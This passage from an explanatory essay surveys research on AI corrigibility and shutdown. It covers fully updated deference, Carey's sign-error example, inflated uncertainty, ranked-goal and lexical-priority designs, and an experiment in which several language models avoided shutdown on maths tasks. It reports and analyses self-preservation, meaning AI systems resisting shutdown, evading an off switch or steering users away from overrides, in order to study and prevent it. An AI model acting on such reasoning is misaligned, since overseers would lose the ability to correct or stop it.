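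This makes sense if the measurements are good, because ninety-nine of them should outweigh a few hasty messages and would have shown any harm from tidying. But suppose they leave out two hours that the user later spends looking for deleted mail. Tidying then loses her an hour while appearing to save her one. She says stop 73% of the time, so she would need about 433 commands on average to reach a lead of 200 overrides. If the assistant takes another measurement before each command, she will almost certainly never catch up, because the lead she needs rises by about 2 each time and her actual lead rises by at most 1.

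### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a capable AI would see this coming and resist shutdown early. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument for an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is the right one:

1. No single outcome is close to the best under all three functions.
2. The AI believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right. If they switched it off, they would go on to do fairly well by that function.
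3. The AI starts to pursue the first function and sees its programmers reach for the switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.
4. The AI could guess between these two or pursue a compromise. Shutting down is better than either, as long as people would do well enough by the right function.
5. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself.
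6. An AI that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still unsure.

For example, suppose the compromise scores 50 out of 100 under either remaining function, and people would score 60 under the right one, so the AI prefers to shut down. If it could instead learn the right function and score 90, it would prefer to stay on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about U. They warned that if there were other sources, an agent might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. For the inbox assistant with μ = σ = 1, learning U exactly from another source is worth 1.083 hours, the same as deferring to a perfectly rational user and more than the 0.875 hours from deferring to a noisy one.

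Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. The AI has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour depends on which reward function is right, and then it can learn the function by watching them. If people would behave the same way under all the remaining functions and still do well, the AI could probably find something that does even better under all of them. If no evidence bears on which function is right, the AI treats the average of the functions as a fixed goal.

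On Arbital, T stands for the goal the AI would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect, and V for what people really value. If T matches V, the designers have solved the larger problem of giving an AI the right values. If it doesn't, the AI resists shutdown just as it would if the designers had given it T from the start. It also resists changes to its learning rule, since a new rule would lead to some other goal. In the example of the missing search time, T values tidying at +1 hour and V values it at −1.

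The AI would defer after all this only if it concluded from the programmers' behaviour that even its final estimate will be worse than theirs. But an ordinary Bayesian agent would use that information to improve its estimate and then trust the result. Arbital leaves open how to build an agent that reasons differently.

### Whether the learned values are right

Ivan Vendrov, who writes about AI alignment, replied that this is not a strong argument against giving AI systems uncertain goals. In Yudkowsky's example, none of the three functions is the true human one, so the AI gives the true function zero probability from the start. Vendrov treated that as a separate problem and assumed one of the three is correct. The AI then refuses to shut down because it believes shutdown would be bad for people. He argued that people should want it to stay on if it is right, and that more capable AIs should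 be wrong less often.

He conceded that a capable AI could still hold false beliefs, because of a bug or because developers select AI systems more for effective action than for accuracy. But he pointed out that bugs threaten almost any approach to alignment.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that Vendrov had set aside the problem that many researchers hope corrigibility will solve. These researchers doubt that anyone can write down a learning procedure that would reach the right values, even with unlimited data. They want an agent that accepts correction when the procedure goes wrong, and uncertainty about the goal cannot provide this once the agent has used all the evidence. Christiano allowed that uncertainty might still be useful if AI systems remain far from that point. Vendrov found this helpful and suggested that the two might disagree only about how best to explain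 the problem.

Another participant doubted that greater capability would remove the mistakes. What counts as a mistake depends partly on the AI's own learning rule, so an AI with a bad rule could reason perfectly and still reach the wrong values.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a similar exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal zero probability. He also argued that small errors in the AI's goal need not matter much, because people who got 99.9% of the benefit of the right goal would probably still be far better off than without the AI's help.

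Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops gathering evidence well before it is certain, once more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it. For any learning rule that anyone can state today, he expects the AI's average goal at that point to be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

The blog's author concluded that the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. This can happen without zero probabilities, as in the example of the inbox assistant, whose Gaussian belief rules nothing out. If the assistant stopped taking measurements, enough overrides would always change its mind. But while misleading measurements arrive as fast as the user's commands, she cannot send enough overrides to correct it.

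### A wrong sign in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can ignore every order even while it is completely unsure of the human's preferences. The preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus into a plus, and the agent doesn't know this could have happened.

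| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty AI | 2 | 54 |

The human recommends an action, and the AI decides whether to follow it. The faulty AI prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so no information about θ would change its choice. It also assumes that the human picks the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If she recommends the safe action, the AI concludes that she chose it at random.

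In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1. The human then loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her average payoff is negative whatever orders she gives, and −1.05 at best.

An off switch that the AI may ignore doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty AI expects 2 or 54 from continuing. The human does better if the AI's designers hard-code it to obey a shutdown command. In this version, the risky action takes two steps, and she can stop the AI after the first. If she always orders the safe action and shuts the AI down when it disobeys, she gets 1 from a correct AI and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0, since even the faulty AI then does what she wants.

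The improvement disappears if the AI can reach the same result by a route where the command doesn't work. The faulty AI takes that route because she might otherwise shut it down by mistake, and the best average is again −1.05. Carey considers several ways to make the AI stay within reach of the switch:

- A reward of 100 for shutting down makes every AI shut down, including the correct ones, so the human gets 0.
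- A reward equal to what the AI would have earned by continuing, in the spirit of Armstrong's utility indifference, works if avoiding the switch costs the AI 0.01. It fails if avoiding the switch earns the AI 0.01, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts.
- Exact indifference leaves the AI's choice undefined. Telling the AI to obey the human whenever it is indifferent would make it obey her wherever it has an off switch, so it would have no autonomy left.

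These failures don't contradict the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues or Milli and colleagues, which assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed would not catch every such error. Carey imagines an AI that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. It believes that it predicts every order correctly, so it passes the trial. It then performs the bad action forever, which means that it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

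Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, separate from the rest of the AI, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The AI should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the AI's prior or reward function is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

### Confidence from the inside

An assistant with accurate measurements and one with misleading measurements can both arrive at μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. After the same commands, they also compute the same m(n), because nothing else in the formula could differ. Each calculates that its user would be better off if it carried on. The actual value of U determines whether that is true, and neither assistant can observe U directly.

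They would probably receive different commands. A user with β = 1 says stop 27% of the time if tidying really saves an hour, and more than 99% of the time if it wastes five hours. Ten stops in a row would therefore make an onlooker suspect that the assistant's belief is wrong, but the assistant can revise only its estimate of U.

A designer who allows for the error would want the assistant to stop sooner. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant's belief is right and a 10% chance that tidying wastes five hours. Before any command, she values tidying at 0.4 hours. After one order to stop, she values it at −0.75 hours and wants the assistant to obey, although its threshold is 200 orders. She could add this possibility to the assistant's prior, but that would protect the user only from errors she had thought of.

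*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that treats its objective as settled. Such an agent learns nothing about its goal from an override and doesn't expect overrides to correct its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Whatever the goal is, the possibility of an override then only lowers the agent's chance of success. An agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would not destroy people, but it could still arrange matters so that they never used their veto.

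According to Clark, an agent prefers to defer if it is uncertain, its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects to make mistakes in carrying it out also has a reason to keep its overseers. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how often real systems treat their goals as settled.

### Making the agent more uncertain

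One remedy is to set σ higher than the evidence justifies, but the agent may then ask when asking loses the user time. If σ is set to 2 instead of 1, the inbox assistant asks before tidying and stops after a single override. If σ should have been 1, the user loses an average of 0.125 hours when the assistant asks, although it calculates that she gains 0.21 hours. If σ should have been 0.1, she loses an average of 0.267 hours, or 16 minutes.

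The effect of a wide prior also fades as the assistant takes measurements. Whether the assistant starts with σ = 1 or σ = 10, its σ is about 0.1 after 99 measurements, and the threshold is 200 in the first case and 198 in the second. To keep the assistant uncertain, its designers would have to make it distrust its measurements.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the effect of inflating an agent's uncertainty in a modified game, where a designer programs an agent for an unknown customer. The value of an action varies across customers according to a Gaussian, and the agent gets a noisy observation of the value for its own customer. The designer can make the agent more willing to defer by telling it that the observation is noisier than it really is. The average value of the game peaks when the agent's uncertainty, σ, matches the correct posterior, and falls as σ increases further.

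The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. An extreme case shows why. Suppose the human is perfectly rational, each action's value is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and an agent proposes one action for her to allow or stop. One agent observes the values exactly, while another ignores its observations and picks at random.

| Number of possible actions | 1 | 2 | 10 |
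|---|---|---|---|
| Average value if the agent uses its observations | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.54 |
| Average value if it ignores them | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the agent has only one possible action, its ignorance doesn't make the outcome worse, because the human stops the action whenever it is harmful. If the agent has ten possible actions, the human can still reject a bad proposal, but she cannot tell the agent which action would have been best.

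Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. More uncertainty about θ would not fix Carey's sign error, because the faulty AI already gives both values of θ a probability of one half, the maximum uncertainty. The error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward, which the AI treats as certain.

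### Ranking obedience above the task

Two recent proposals make agents defer without relying on uncertainty. Nayebi's agent computes a weighted sum of its scores on five ranked goals: deference, switch access, truthfulness, low impact and the task. It scores +1 on deference for waiting for the human's answer and −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off. The truthfulness score is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise. The impact score penalises actions that change which other goals the agent could still achieve, and the task score lies between −B and B.

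Suppose B is 10 and every irreversible action has an impact penalty of at least 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, in the order above, then satisfy Nayebi's conditions for one round. Waiting scores 2 × 73 = 146 more on deference. Truthfulness, impact and the task can offset at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 of this, so the agent waits if doing so leaves the switch intact. It does this however confident it is about U, and even if the task score has the wrong sign.

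The agent waits for approval before every action. When μ = σ = β = 1, the inbox user loses 0.125 hours per job as a result. As the agent becomes surer that a job saves an hour, the loss rises to 0.269 hours.

Developers would also have to learn the scores from data. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible in a single round. For the weights above, the limit is about three times the planning error plus twelve times the error in the learned total score. Even with no planning error, an error of 0.01 in the total score would allow a failure rate of up to 12%. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because it would multiply the errors too.

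Obedience doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since the human may approve something harmful. Nayebi's guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human always stops an action when she should expect it to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

The theorem for many rounds has a much stricter condition. If a reward one round later counts γ times as much, every safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three are larger. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. This limits the theorem to agents that give almost no weight to anything beyond the next round or two. Its guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds also allows no error,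 because the permitted error is proportional to the agent's lowest expected task score minus B, a difference that cannot be positive.

No choice of weights protects an agent after an attacker has rewritten it. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, since such a program could also solve the halting problem. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

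Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown commands *lexical priority*. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's command, and considers the task only if they are tied. Whether it prefers to be on or off therefore depends on what the human has said. Thorstad gives his dog as an everyday example. It would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked.

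A large fixed bonus for obedience would not be enough. A bonus worth ten hours outweighs one one-hour task, but not eleven of them. With an infinite bonus, the agent could not tell a better task from a worse one, because infinity plus one hour equals infinity plus two hours. Lexical priority avoids both problems by comparing options on obedience first and using task value only to break ties.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this priority into the agent because learning it from examples is unreliable. If the examples don't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, the agent may learn to prefer whichever option, "on" or "off", people chose more often.

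Absolute priorities are also difficult to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues consider a shutdown command easier to handle, provided that stopping is safe, because the command is relatively clear. An autopilot can switch off because a pilot is there to take over. But an inbox assistant that was unsure whether its user had sent a shutdown command might do nothing except check for messages, since even a tiny reduction in the chance of missing the command would outrank all its other work. With finite weights like Nayebi's, a small enough reduction would not outweigh that work.

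How to implement lexical priority is an open question. The simplest way to try it with a language model is to state the priority in the instructions. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it 2% of the time.

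Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages. Some of the resistance may have been confusion about what to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained that they should shut down by asking for the next problem.
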